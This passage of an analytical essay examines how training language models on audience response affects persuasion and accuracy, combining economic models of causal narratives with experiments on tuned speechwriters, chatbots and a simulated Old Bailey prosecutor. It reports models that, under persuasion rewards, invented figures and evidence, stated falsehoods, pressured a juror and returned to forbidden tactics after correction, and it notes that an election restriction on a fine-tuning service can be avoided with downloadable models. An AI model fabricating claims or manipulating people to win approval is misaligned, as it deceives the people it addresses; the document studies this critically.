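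Cheng and You trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the sender) to persuade a Llama model with 8 billion (the receiver), which they did not train. They took about 2,700 claims from debate websites and other collections of arguments, and always told the sender to argue for the claim. They rewarded the sender according to how far the receiver's stance moved towards the claim, whether or not the claim was true.

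The weight on the KL penalty was 0.001. At the theoretical optimum, a score advantage of only 0.01 would multiply the odds of one text over another by about 22,000. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but a penalty this small does little to keep the model close to the original.

The table gives the average movement on a seven-point scale after three rounds of conversation. PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

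| Receiver | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, used in training | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The gains carried over to receivers not used in training, so the sender had learned more than the quirks of a single model. But the choice of receiver made a bigger difference than training. So did the choice of sender, since DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, moved the Llama receiver by 1.27 points. When the trained models could send only one message, they barely moved the Llama receiver.

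The evidence that the models behaved strategically is weaker. Bayesian persuasion predicts the largest gains when the receiver is undecided. Cheng and You found larger gains when the receiver's initial confidence in the claim was medium to high, which only partly fits that prediction. They also found that larger models' messages became less alike as a conversation went on. They interpret this as the models adapting what they reveal, but the models may simply have been avoiding repetition.

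DeepSeek-R1 shifted all three receivers by more than a point, which is hard to reconcile with the receivers being rational. A rational receiver that knows the sender must always defend the claim should discount its arguments, so its beliefs should not move in the sender's favour on average unless it was too sceptical to begin with. Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge the Llama receiver's reactions to DeepSeek-R1. These judges, however, found the direction of the change reasonable in 77 per cent of cases after the first round and 85 per cent after the third, so people may find it natural to give way to a one-sided argument.

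The experiment therefore supports one part of the analogy, that repeated selection can make a model more persuasive when the reward doesn't depend on the truth. It can't show whether competition would bring back true accounts, because the receiver never changed and no policy produced results.

### When the model can invent the record

The analogy is weakest where the economists assume that every story has to fit the real public record, because a language model can make up a better figure than the record supports. Under their assumption, someone who believes D's story about inequality can look up how often inequality fell without C in power, and after enough failures she will be disappointed by what she finds.

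Cheng and You's examples show that their set-up did little to discourage inaccurate claims. DeepSeek-R1, as the sender, had to argue that society stigmatises physical violence too much compared with other kinds of harm. When the receiver asked for statistics, it supplied average prison sentences, a university study that had supposedly found 30 per cent shorter sentences for psychological abuse, and several other exact figures. The receiver found the sentencing figures "particularly striking" and moved towards the claim. The figures may have been accurate, but the sender would have earned the same reward if they were not.

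In another example, the claim was that ice melts when heated enough. The untrained sender gave a short, correct explanation, and the receiver stayed neutral. After training with PPO, the sender wrote a much longer answer and falsely stated that the melting point rises as the ice gets warmer. The receiver began to lean towards the claim. This is a single conversation about a true claim, but it shows that training on persuasion can reward an explanation that contains a mistake. More generally, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

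If listeners accept any figures they hear, even invented ones, the theoretical limits on false correlations and on how far a false story can move a belief also do not apply.

Human politicians invent figures too, so this is partly a weakness of the economists' model. But opponents and journalists can check a false figure in a public speech. A chatbot can produce one in a private conversation to answer the specific doubt a listener has raised, and nobody else may ever see it.

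The harm depends on how much people rely on such figures. In the tax example, suppose the low-tax side claims certain success, and listeners' beliefs are a weighted average of this claim and the real record. If the claim has a weight of 0.1, the true narrative wins about 53 per cent of the time instead of 60. It wins 44 per cent of the time at a weight of 0.2 and 32 per cent at 0.3. Above 0.48 it never wins, because denial can then raise more than 2.4 even when the record contains no successes. If the high-tax side exaggerated in the same way, the true narrative could still win up to a weight of about 0.55.

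## Whether people respond to causal stories as the theory assumes

These calculations all assume that listeners accept a causal story, fit it to the record and act on the result. If real people ignored false stories or recognized them as false, a training loop would give those stories little reward. Economists have tested the theory's assumptions in paid experiments and surveys, and the results support some better than others.

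### Two opposite stories about the same data

Charles and Kendall tested whether a story could influence people who had no earlier opinion. They built a sixteen-row table from the four-row pattern and used neutral labels for a choice between blue and green, a symbol called Z, and an outcome Y that was either on or off. They told participants that no hidden variables were involved and that their choice would have the same effects as in the table. In all, 1,527 Americans worked through this table online, and 103 students did so in a laboratory at the London School of Economics.

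Each participant used a slider to set how often to choose blue, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). They set it first after seeing only the table, then after reading one story, and finally with a second story beside the first. Charles and Kendall presented the stories as advice that might or might not be useful. As with the four-row table, the best setting is 0.5, and the theory predicts 0.75 for someone who accepts the chain story. It predicts between 0.22 and 0.41 for someone who accepts the collider story, in which the colour and the symbol are separate causes.

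The stories shifted people's choices in the predicted directions, but by less than the theory predicts. The average setting was 0.18 higher after the chain story than after the collider story, while the theory predicts a gap of at least 0.34. Some of the shortfall may come from a general reluctance to choose settings far from the middle. With a different table, which had no misleading correlations and a best setting of 0.25, people chose 0.33 on average before reading any story.

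The chain story influenced people's choices even when it favored the worse option. In another version of the table, choosing blue cut the chance of a good outcome from two in three to one in three. Many people who read the chain story still chose blue more than half the time.

To test whether people simply followed the advice they were given, Charles and Kendall also showed them the chain story beside a control table in which Z was unrelated to the other variables. Participants could see from the table that the story was wrong, yet 47 per cent of those online and 27 per cent of the students moved at least slightly towards its advice. Excluding them hardly changed the results for the main table.

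The comparison between the two tables gives the theory weaker support. After the chain story, the average setting was 0.07 higher with the main table than with the control table, but it had already been 0.04 higher before anyone read a story. On this rough comparison, misleading correlations added only about 0.03 to the story's effect. An instruction to choose blue more often, without any story, also worked nearly as well as the chain story. If a model were tuned on an audience like this, much of its reward would come from giving advice, whether or not the data seemed to support it.

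### Causes that people see for themselves

Only a quarter of the online participants started close to 0.5, while half started above it and a quarter below. Some were probably guessing, but the skew above 0.5 was stronger than with the control table, and Charles and Kendall suspected that many people had worked out the chain story on their own.

To check this, they asked 201 other people to study the tables and write advice for later participants, and paid them each time a reader found it helpful. For the main table, about a quarter of the entries contained no usable advice. Of the rest, about half were correct and about half favoured one colour. The chain story appeared in 14.5 per cent of all entries and the collider story in 2 per cent. Almost nobody wrote the chain story for the control table. People who wrote it tended to follow it themselves and were more confident than those who gave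 correct advice. Later participants who read it chose blue more often, although its writers had no reason to deceive them.

In the benchmark model, a false narrative affects politics only when it is part of a platform. If people also invent false narratives themselves, these can outlast the campaign that used them. In the tax example, if half of each group believed the denial narrative whatever anyone said, high taxes would be in force about 43 per cent of the time instead of 60, because these people would also see little point in turning out for high taxes. But if at least 40 per cent of each group believed the true narrative just as firmly, high taxes would always win.

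Charles and Kendall's participants were less stubborn. Those who had leaned one way moved by about 0.21 when they read a story that pointed the other way, and hardly moved when the story agreed with them. They also mistakenly saw an effect where there was none, which is the opposite of denial. This error is closer to the one an exclusionary narrative relies on, since that narrative also presents a correlation as a cause.

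If half the audience already believes a false story, repeating it to them does little to change their beliefs. A persuasion-tuned model scored on approval would still be rewarded for repeating it, because readers rated the chain story, like correct advice, as more helpful than a bare recommendation.

### Weighing rival stories

When participants saw the chain and collider stories together, their average setting fell between the settings for each story alone. The average also fell in between when Charles and Kendall paired the chain story with a plain summary of the true figures that recommended 0.5. In one version of the experiment they also asked how likely each story was to be true, and 92 per cent of participants gave some probability to both.

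The same thing happened with real topics. Charles and Kendall gave 200 Republicans and Democrats two opposing stories on each of ten subjects, including taxes, sanctions and guns. People gave weight to both stories in 94 per cent of the answers. They were asked how often each story applied in the real world, so some may have meant that each is true at different times. The two parties clearly differed only on guns.

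Eliaz and Spiegler's 2020 model and Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model of persuasion both assume that a person adopts one story and drops the other. If people average the two stories instead, false narratives lose much of their power, as the tax example can show. Suppose each side's supporters give their own side's story a weight of w and the other side's story a weight of 1 − w, so that people who turn out for low taxes partly expect the service to fail. This calculation is new and uses the earlier invented numbers.

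| Weight on own side's story | Share of time with high taxes |
|---|---|
| 1 (the benchmark) | 60% |
| 0.9 | 64% |
| 0.75 | 75% |
| 0.6 or less | 100% |

The cut-off of 0.6 is the ratio of group 1's propensity for high taxes to group 2's propensity for low taxes, 3 to 5. If group 2's propensity were 10, false narratives would disappear only if people gave their own side's story a weight of 0.3 or less. The experiment's shifts were at most about half the predicted size, which would correspond to a weight of about 0.5 or less. But its participants could see the full table and had no party to be loyal to. A voter who hears only one side may give that side's story far more weight.

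### Hope, caution and fit

The slider let people compromise between two stories, so it could not show which one they would choose if they had to pick, as voters do. In *Choice with Competing Models*, Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) had 414 people in a Zurich laboratory choose between two advisers. Each adviser had a causal model that linked an investment, a payoff and two other variables, and each recommended an amount to invest. Participants could open any of 18 charts of accurate data, some of which showed how two variables moved together while a third stayed fixed. One adviser was right in 14 rounds, and both were wrong in four others.

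The average participant picked the right adviser in 10 of the 14 rounds, compared with 7 expected from guessing. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about three-fifths of participants worked out which correlations each model implied and looked for the charts that would show which adviser was right. Around 18 per cent did not use the data. Participants did no better when the stakes were tripled, and people on one political side did no better than people on the other. When both advisers were wrong, most people chose the one whose model contradicted the data less often, rather than the one whose recommended amount was closer to the best.

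Only about 4 per cent of participants followed whichever adviser promised most, as in the 2020 model, while about 18 per cent guarded against the worst outcome. In an earlier experiment, described in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, Ambuehl and Thysen found more people who followed attractive promises, but they did not tell participants what they would earn if the other adviser was right.

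More people followed the higher promise when Ambuehl and Thysen withheld the models and charts. About a third then did so, mostly by mistake. Suppose that following adviser A pays 72 francs if A is right and 18 if B is right, while following B pays 48 if B is right and 42 if A is right. Each adviser states the payoffs he expects, so A promises 72 for following him and 42 for following B, while B promises 48 for following him and 18 for following A. Both of A's figures are higher than B's, so A's advice looks safer as well as more profitable, although it carries the bigger risk. When the screen showed what each choice would pay in either case, fewer than one person in ten chose the riskier adviser.

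Political promises usually take the misleading form, because each side predicts what its own plan and its opponent's plan would achieve. Tuning AI systems on audience response could therefore favour bold promises even if people are naturally cautious.

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, give more direct evidence that an explanation's fit with the facts affects how persuasive it is. In the setting described in an earlier version of the paper, financial advisers explain a company's record to investors, and the advisers' incentives may differ from the investors'. The advisers' explanations shifted investors' beliefs about the company's future performance, and explanations that fit the facts better were more persuasive. Advisers expected this, so they shaped self-serving stories to match the record. As Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory predicts, the need to fit the facts limited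 the stories advisers told but did not make those stories honest.

Wishful thinking can still determine which story people believe when two fit the evidence about equally well. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) finds that motivated reasoning has especially large effects on people who adopt only the account that fits best. This makes sense because a small bias can switch such a person from one account to the other, changing her belief sharply, whereas someone who averages the two would move only a little.

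The mobilisation model doesn't depend on the hope rule, and none of these experiments measured turnout. But the model assumes that believers never test their story against the record, and most of the Zurich participants tested theirs.

In the tax example, the exclusionary narrative would be harder to expose than denial. A voter can reject denial using one chart that shows the service working more often when taxes are high. To reject the exclusionary narrative, she has to look at group 1's years in office separately and see that the service worked 80 per cent of the time with high taxes and never with low ones. About a fifth of the Zurich participants could use the simpler kind of chart but not the kind that holds a third variable fixed.

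### What people said caused inflation

Voters rarely have such charts, and they bring opinions of their own. When American inflation surged in late 2021, Andre, Haaland and colleagues began asking people to explain it in their own words. For *Narratives about the Macroeconomy* (2026), they surveyed more than 10,000 households and 100 academic economists and drew each answer as a causal graph.

Households gave simpler explanations than the economists did. They tended to mention either supply or demand, and more often supply, while the economists often mentioned both. Many households blamed government mismanagement, and Republicans did so much more often than Democrats. Many also blamed corporate greed, which none of the economists did. The mix of explanations sometimes changed sharply from one survey to the next.

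Andre and colleagues then tested whether a story changes what people expect. In spring 2022, some households read that inflation came from pent-up demand after the pandemic, and others read that it came from the energy crisis. The first group expected lower inflation over the next year than the second. In June 2022, after the central bank had tightened policy, people who read that loose monetary policy had contributed to inflation also expected lower inflation than those who read about energy.

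A third experiment comes closest to testing the theory's central assumption, that people use a story to interpret data. Households read a story blaming inflation on either government spending or the energy crisis, and then saw either a high or a low forecast of government spending. The higher forecast raised expected inflation only among those who had read that spending was to blame.

These explanations were all plausible, and several may have been partly true. The experiments therefore show that emphasizing one cause can change expectations, but not that false causes do so more than true ones. Beliefs about which party deserves the blame may also be harder to change than beliefs about prices. Alonso and colleagues found that partisan opinions are extremely hard to change where it is unclear which government is responsible.

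### What politicians earn from blame

Real political rewards are smaller than the shifts in these experiments. Bilotta and colleagues measured donation gains for members of Congress by comparing counties. Twitter spread early in some counties because of a 2007 festival in Texas. If a politician's tweets matter, donations should rise more in these counties than in others in months when that politician blames more. Blame brought in about 1.6 per cent more donors, while credit only raised the average gift slightly.

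Bilotta and colleagues estimate that blame persuaded just under 1 per cent of people to donate, a share similar to estimates for political advertising. They regard this as a lower bound. In their survey of voters, the gain after days of nothing but blame was 1.4 percentage points among people who got political news from social media, and smaller and uncertain among everyone else.

The response was much larger on Twitter itself, where tweets that assigned blame received nearly four times as many retweets as others. Politicians often assign blame when people are already angry, so some of this difference may come from the timing rather than the content. A reward model trained on old tweets would still learn the pattern, because its only task is to predict which texts spread.

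Politicians also assign blame or claim credit more often than they used to, in nearly half of their tweets in 2023 compared with about a fifth in 2012. The rise remains when Bilotta and colleagues compare the same politicians on the same topics. But it is not clear evidence that politicians were learning from their audience, because claims of credit became more common too, even though they get less of a response than blame.

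Experimental evidence also suggests that assigning blame can change how people vote. In *Framing blame*, people read news articles about a national problem. Those whose article blamed political elites were more likely to say they would vote for a populist party and less likely to favour the largest party in government, partly because the article changed whom they held responsible. Such an article resembles an exclusionary narrative, although the experiment did not depend on whether the elites were really at fault.

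### How strong the reward would be

The evidence that people reward causal blame is better than the evidence that they reward falsehood. Bilotta and colleagues found that claims of blame were less sound than claims of credit and were rewarded more, but they did not compare sound blame with unsound blame. In the Zurich laboratory, false causal models did worse than true ones. An audience that behaved like the Zurich participants would push an AI model towards the truth whenever its developer let it choose what to argue for.

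That choice isn't available when a campaign has already settled on a policy that doesn't work. Charles and Kendall's results suggest that many people would partly accept a false story drafted by the campaign's model, even when shown the figures.

How fast training would find the more rewarding stories depends on what the developer measures. If about half of an audience supports a candidate, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point gain at the usual level of statistical significance requires roughly 39,000 people for each of the two messages compared. A ten-point gain requires about 400 per message. Few campaigns could tune a model on vote intentions if each comparison needed 39,000 people per message, and the one-point gain from blame followed whole days of it, not a single message. Retweets give a much clearer signal, and messages that assign blame get more of them.

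The audience's willingness to check matters most, and it is probably lower online than in a laboratory. Before the Zurich experiment, Ambuehl and Thysen ran pilots on Prolific, the website where Charles and Kendall recruited their online participants. More than 80 per cent of pilot participants never opened a chart.

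## What models tuned on audience response have produced

Several research teams have used audience response to train language models or filter their output, then counted the populist phrases, invented figures, inaccurate claims and manipulative tactics in what the models wrote. A false causal narrative can contain any or none of these, so the results show more about how tuning affects a model's style and factual accuracy than about whether it changes the causes the model gives for events.

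### Speeches tuned on simulated votes

El and Zou came closest to imitating a campaign. They had two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write one-paragraph speeches for real candidates for Congress. They told the models to be as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the candidate's biography. They then trained the models on the responses of their twenty simulated voters in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned only from the speech in each pair that most voters preferred. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict what each voter had thought of both speeches.

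The trained models wrote speeches for 1,024 new candidates. The simulated voters compared these with the untrained model's speeches, and a larger model, GPT-4o, checked each speech for populist language and disinformation.

| Model and training | Share of votes against the untrained model | Speeches with populist language | Speeches with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.7% | 5.7% |
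| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 29.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 25.0% | 6.4% |

In their abstract, El and Zou report a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. The vote gain comes from Llama with text feedback, while both increases come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama with text feedback produced slightly more disinformation than Qwen's figure, with a 26 per cent increase, and less populist rhetoric, with an 8.5 per cent increase.

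The increases are also relative. The 22.3 per cent increase is a rise from 5.7 to 7.0 per cent of speeches, or about 13 more speeches out of 1,024. If the two sets of speeches were independent samples, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four. The rise in Qwen's populist language, about 34 speeches, would appear by chance about one time in ten. But all four trained models moved in the same direction on both measures, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

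El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language rose again in all four trained models, by 19 per cent on average in relative terms. Disinformation rose slightly in three and fell in one, and the average change was zero.

El and Zou measured the untrained models again in the repeat. The instructions for writing speeches mention voters but do not describe them, so the difference between the two measurements gives a rough idea of the noise. Untrained Llama used populist language in 23.0 per cent of speeches the first time and 20.9 per cent the second. That difference of 2.1 points is larger than the increase after training in the first experiment (1.4 to 2.0 points) but smaller than the increase in the second (3.0 to 3.5 points).

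In the social media task, the two models wrote posts about news articles, and simulated users chose which post to like. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 per cent before training to 4.0 per cent after rejection fine-tuning and 4.8 per cent after text feedback. Llama's share fell from 7.8 per cent to 6.6 and 5.5 per cent respectively, even though its posts won more likes than before.

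The two models' rates started far apart and finished close together, as they would if the simulated users liked a moderate number of added figures. That explanation fits only part of the data. With the second audience, text feedback again left the rates close, at 4.8 and 5.7 per cent, but rejection fine-tuning lowered both. Whatever the explanation, a model can become more popular with an audience while inventing less.

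### How far to trust a simulated audience

GPT-4o-mini simulated all the voters in the main experiment, using short character sketches. The two sketches that El and Zou print describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

A bigger problem for testing the economists' theory is that the simulated voters have almost no public record that a story would have to fit. After reading two paragraphs about unfamiliar candidates, they may choose on tone alone. El and Zou note that real people could use outside knowledge to penalize made-up claims, and that a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style.

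They tested one result on people. Thirty-eight participants compared sales pitches for 49 products, and Llama's pitches after text feedback won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent. Simulated customers had chosen them 55.9 per cent of the time. The two figures are close, but the test covered only pitches for electronics. No real people chose between the campaign speeches, a choice in which party loyalty and memories of past governments would matter much more.

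The experiment also lacks a third version of each model, trained on speeches picked at random, to separate the effect of the votes from the effect of further training. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes models that became less truthful on a standard test after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, without any measure of audience response. Models trained on a similar amount of text from Reddit declined about as much. A fall in accuracy after training is therefore not enough to show that an audience rewarded inaccuracy, although the same thing may not have happened to El and Zou's models, which learned mostly from speeches they had generated themselves rather than from posts by other people and systems.

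El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini itself to write the speeches. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the job because it concerned elections, but accepted the sales and social media tasks. A campaign could avoid that restriction by using a downloadable model, as El and Zou did.

### Belief change in conversations with people

Real audiences give stronger evidence. The largest study of a tuned model's effect on them is by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants, counting people again if they returned, and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated their accuracy. Its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

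The cleanest test of tuning used two Llama models, one fifty times the size of the other. Without tuning, they moved people's opinions by an average of 7.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When a reward model chose each reply from at least 12 drafts, the effect grew by 2.3 points. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points, or about one more inaccurate claim in every 45.

Training the same models to imitate highly persuasive conversations instead raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. Some of those conversations came from larger models and may have been more accurate to begin with. Still, a developer can tune a model on successful persuasion without making it less accurate, although in this case the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from zero.

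Reward-model selection added less to the companies' own leading models, about 0.6 points on a base of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for selection to make much difference. All the drafts for a reply also came from the same prompt, so the reward model could not, for example, replace a factual argument with a moral one. A system that could select among strategies might gain more, but it would also have more opportunity to find a false narrative that persuades people.

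The largest loss of accuracy came from OpenAI's own training, which nobody outside the company can inspect. Its March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI may not have been aiming for political persuasion. The comparison shows only that ordinary commercial training can change persuasiveness and accuracy by more than the researchers' deliberate tuning did.

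*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports a smaller experiment with a different result about which kind of tuning works. In it, 835 Americans read short texts on ten divisive issues, such as enlarging the Supreme Court, and rated their agreement before and after each one. A model trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than an earlier version trained only on conspiracy websites. Further training on pairs of arguments, ranked by how far each had moved earlier readers, added just 0.03.

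So imitation helped in this study and training on a measure of belief change did not, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found the reverse. The ranked pairs came from the same collection as the arguments in the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The study also deserves less weight because one of its results conflicts with most other work: GPT-4's texts, personalised and written to persuade, moved readers no more than neutral ones did. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, found that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points. The smaller study's researchers also did not preregister their analysis or check the accuracy of the texts.

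### Why tuned models become less accurate

Evidence from human audiences suggests that persuasive models lose accuracy because they make more claims with too little care, not because inaccurate claims persuade people better. If inaccurate claims did persuade people better, the loss of accuracy would be a direct result of what the audience rewarded.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence changed opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. A storytelling prompt, which asked for personal experiences and a compelling plot, was less effective than the facts prompt. Prompts that asked the model to listen at length before arguing, or to appeal to the listener's moral values, were less effective than the plain instruction.

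The storytelling result says little about narratives in the economists' sense, because a causal story needs no characters or plot.

Across the eight prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. But the prompts that elicited the most claims also made the leading models less accurate. When the March version of GPT-4o was prompted to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With the other prompts, it made fewer than ten, and 78 per cent were accurate.

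The number of claims explains only part of the gain. Reward-model selection added only about 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for roughly 0.35 of the 2.3 points they gained. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from comparing prompts rather than drafts, but it suggests that the reward model was mostly selecting for something else, perhaps clearer wording, better relevance to the listener's last message or a more convenient account of causes. Nobody has examined the selected drafts to find out.

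Hackenburg and colleagues also told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt, but persuasion did not increase. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. However, a 2.5-point increase leaves most claims unchanged, so this test can't show how persuasive bolder fabrications would be.

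Audiences do little to correct inaccuracy. In their later comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. Models therefore did not have to be inaccurate to be persuasive, but the audience gave developers no reason to prefer accurate ones.

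The 2025 study examined the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given their model, prompt, personalisation and tuning. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

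The link between facts and persuasion is less clear in newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt with seven models and 19,145 people, on the issues of a higher minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Overall, the information prompt was no more persuasive than a plain one. It raised the share of people persuaded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 per cent but lowered the share persuaded by GPT-5 from 20 to 11 per cent.

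Chen and colleagues then had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing named sources and numbers had no clear relationship with how persuasive a conversation was. Conversations tended to be more persuasive when the chatbot suggested a concrete action, and less persuasive when it rebutted the listener or admitted uncertainty and trade-offs. These are only correlations, and they could mislead in either direction. For example, a chatbot may produce more evidence when a listener resists, which would make evidence look useless even if it helped.

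Many true accounts of a political outcome involve several causes and some doubt. If the result on uncertainty reflects cause and effect, a model scored on belief change would learn to leave out these qualifications. The simplified account could then misrepresent what caused the outcome, even if every remaining statement was correct.

### A prosecutor trained to persuade a simulated juror

The closest successor to El and Zou's experiment used reinforcement learning and found much larger changes. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three messages to persuade a juror, played by another language model, that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability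 of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

Before training, the two main Qwen models raised a sceptical juror's probability estimate, which started at 10 per cent, by 49 and 37 points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum possible rise of 90. Their unsupported claims increased from about one per trial to more than six. They also put more pressure on the juror, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". The tendency to invent claims carried over to two tasks the models had not been trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

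The 1804 trial of Francis Smith shows how an invented fact can support a causal story. Smith was tried for murdering Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith, where rumours of a ghost had alarmed the public. A relative had warned Millwood that his white clothes put him at risk during the scare. The record suggests that Smith killed Millwood because he mistook him for the ghost. One invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a ghost that night, which would make the mistake less plausible and murder more plausible.

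Wei and colleagues tested whether the models were inventing knowingly by showing each model its own unsupported claims and asking whether they were facts about the case. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing their inventions, even though these became easier to spot. They made more errors when asked during the trial than when asked separately. Some of the invention therefore looks like confusion rather than deceit.

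In about 8,800 trial conversations, false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics associated with the largest shifts in the juror's belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The finding about false information differs from the results with human audiences, where inaccurate claims had no special advantage. The fixed list of evidence may explain part of the difference. A prosecutor who has used the whole list can add claims only by inventing them, while a chatbot discussing the minimum wage can usually find more real facts. The juror is also a single language model, with the same weaknesses every time.

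Wei and colleagues found that explaining which tactics were off limits, or fine-tuning on clean examples, reduced their use at first, but the models soon returned to them when trained with rewards that depended only on the juror's belief. A model trained to recognise its own fabrications did so almost perfectly, but what it wrote barely changed.

Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for every forbidden tactic worked better. It cut the use of these tactics by more than half, though it reduced pressure on the juror more than distortion of the facts. It also removed most of the gain in persuasion. The models' effect on the juror grew by only about a quarter during training, compared with 75 per cent for the smaller model and more than 100 per cent for the larger one without the penalty. Starting from clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved this trade-off somewhat.

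The same language model acted as the juror, counted the forbidden tactics and applied the penalty, so some of the improvement may come from wording that this model failed to flag.

### Wrong facts and wrong causes

None of these checks would reliably detect a false narrative. Suppose a campaign gives its model the public record, and the model uses it to write coalition D's speech about inequality. El and Zou counted a text as disinformation if it contained a number or other quantity that was not in the prompt, so this speech would pass. It would also pass their check for populism, which looked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checker would rate the speech's figures accurate. Wei and colleagues' auditor would find no invented evidence, though it might detect that the speech misrepresents the record.

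A true causal account could fail the same checks. A candidate might promise to "fight for the people" by keeping the wealth tax because inequality fell in six of the eight years it was in force. If her biography did not contain those figures, El and Zou's checks would flag the speech for populism and disinformation, even though its causal claim is true.

The paper's example of populism shows how close such language can come to an exclusionary narrative. Before training, a model described one candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, its speech set him against "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The new version identifies a culprit but no outcome that voters could check, such as prices or crime, and it does not claim that things go well when the left is out of power. It could be the start of an exclusionary narrative or only an insult.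 The difference affects how much support such a speech would win, because Bilotta and colleagues found that negative tweets without a causal claim did not increase support for politicians.

Selecting for engagement seems to have a similar effect. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) describes a model that predicts how much attention a political post will get on X, Bluesky or Mastodon, and uses it to choose between AI-written versions of real posts. Versions that kept strictly to the facts raised the predicted score by about 0.09 to 0.10, while versions written to attract attention raised it by 0.40 to 0.59 but strayed much further from the original meaning. The attention-seeking versions tended to introduce a speaker, a group or an adversary, or to turn an administrative matter into a moral conflict.

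The theory of blame would predict that pattern, which appeared on all three platforms. But the scores are a model's predictions, not the responses of people who read the new versions. According to the paper, the result also should not be treated as evidence that platforms cause misinformation. The analysis did not distinguish naming an adversary from saying that the adversary caused something.

The experiment with conspiracy websites might have come closer, since conspiracy theories are causal stories about hidden culprits. Texts from the model version trained only on those sites changed readers' attitudes about twice as much as the neutral texts did. Nobody examined whether these texts attributed events to conspiracies, or whether later training on persuasive arguments made such explanations more or less common.

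In the experiments with human audiences, inaccurate claims looked like a by-product of making many claims, so a developer could remove them and might lose little persuasive power. Removing a false narrative would reduce persuasive power more, because in the mobilisation model a campaign for low taxes depends on one.

Penalising invented facts could make false narratives more common. Suppose an honest account shifts an audience's belief by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a false narrative made of accurate figures shifts it by 0.5, and the same narrative with an invented figure shifts it by 0.6. Without a penalty, training favours the version with the invented figure. With Wei and colleagues' penalty of 0.3, the scores become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and training favours the false narrative with accurate figures. The honest account would score highest only if the auditor could recognise false causes as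 well as false facts.

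## Whether true accounts can hold or regain their audience

Even if no auditor recognises a false narrative, people may drop it once they have lived with the results. In the tax example, false narratives lose support after low taxes have been in force for long enough. But group 2's preference for low taxes makes it harder for the true account to win support there. Other economists have asked whether true accounts win more support when everybody wants the same thing and people disagree only about how to get it.

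### Why an oversimple account keeps coming back

Levy, Razin and Young (2021), in *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism*, model two groups that both want to reduce crime. The complex group knows that policing and social programmes, such as youth services and job schemes, both reduce it. The simple group believes that only policing does, so its causal model leaves out a true cause. Both groups see how much past governments spent on each policy and what happened to crime, and each uses ordinary regression to estimate the effects of the policies it believes in.

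Suppose one unit of either policy cuts crime by 1, and the budget allows 1 unit of a single policy or about 0.71 units of each. The complex group would split the money and cut crime by 1.41. The simple group would spend it all on policing and cut crime by 1.

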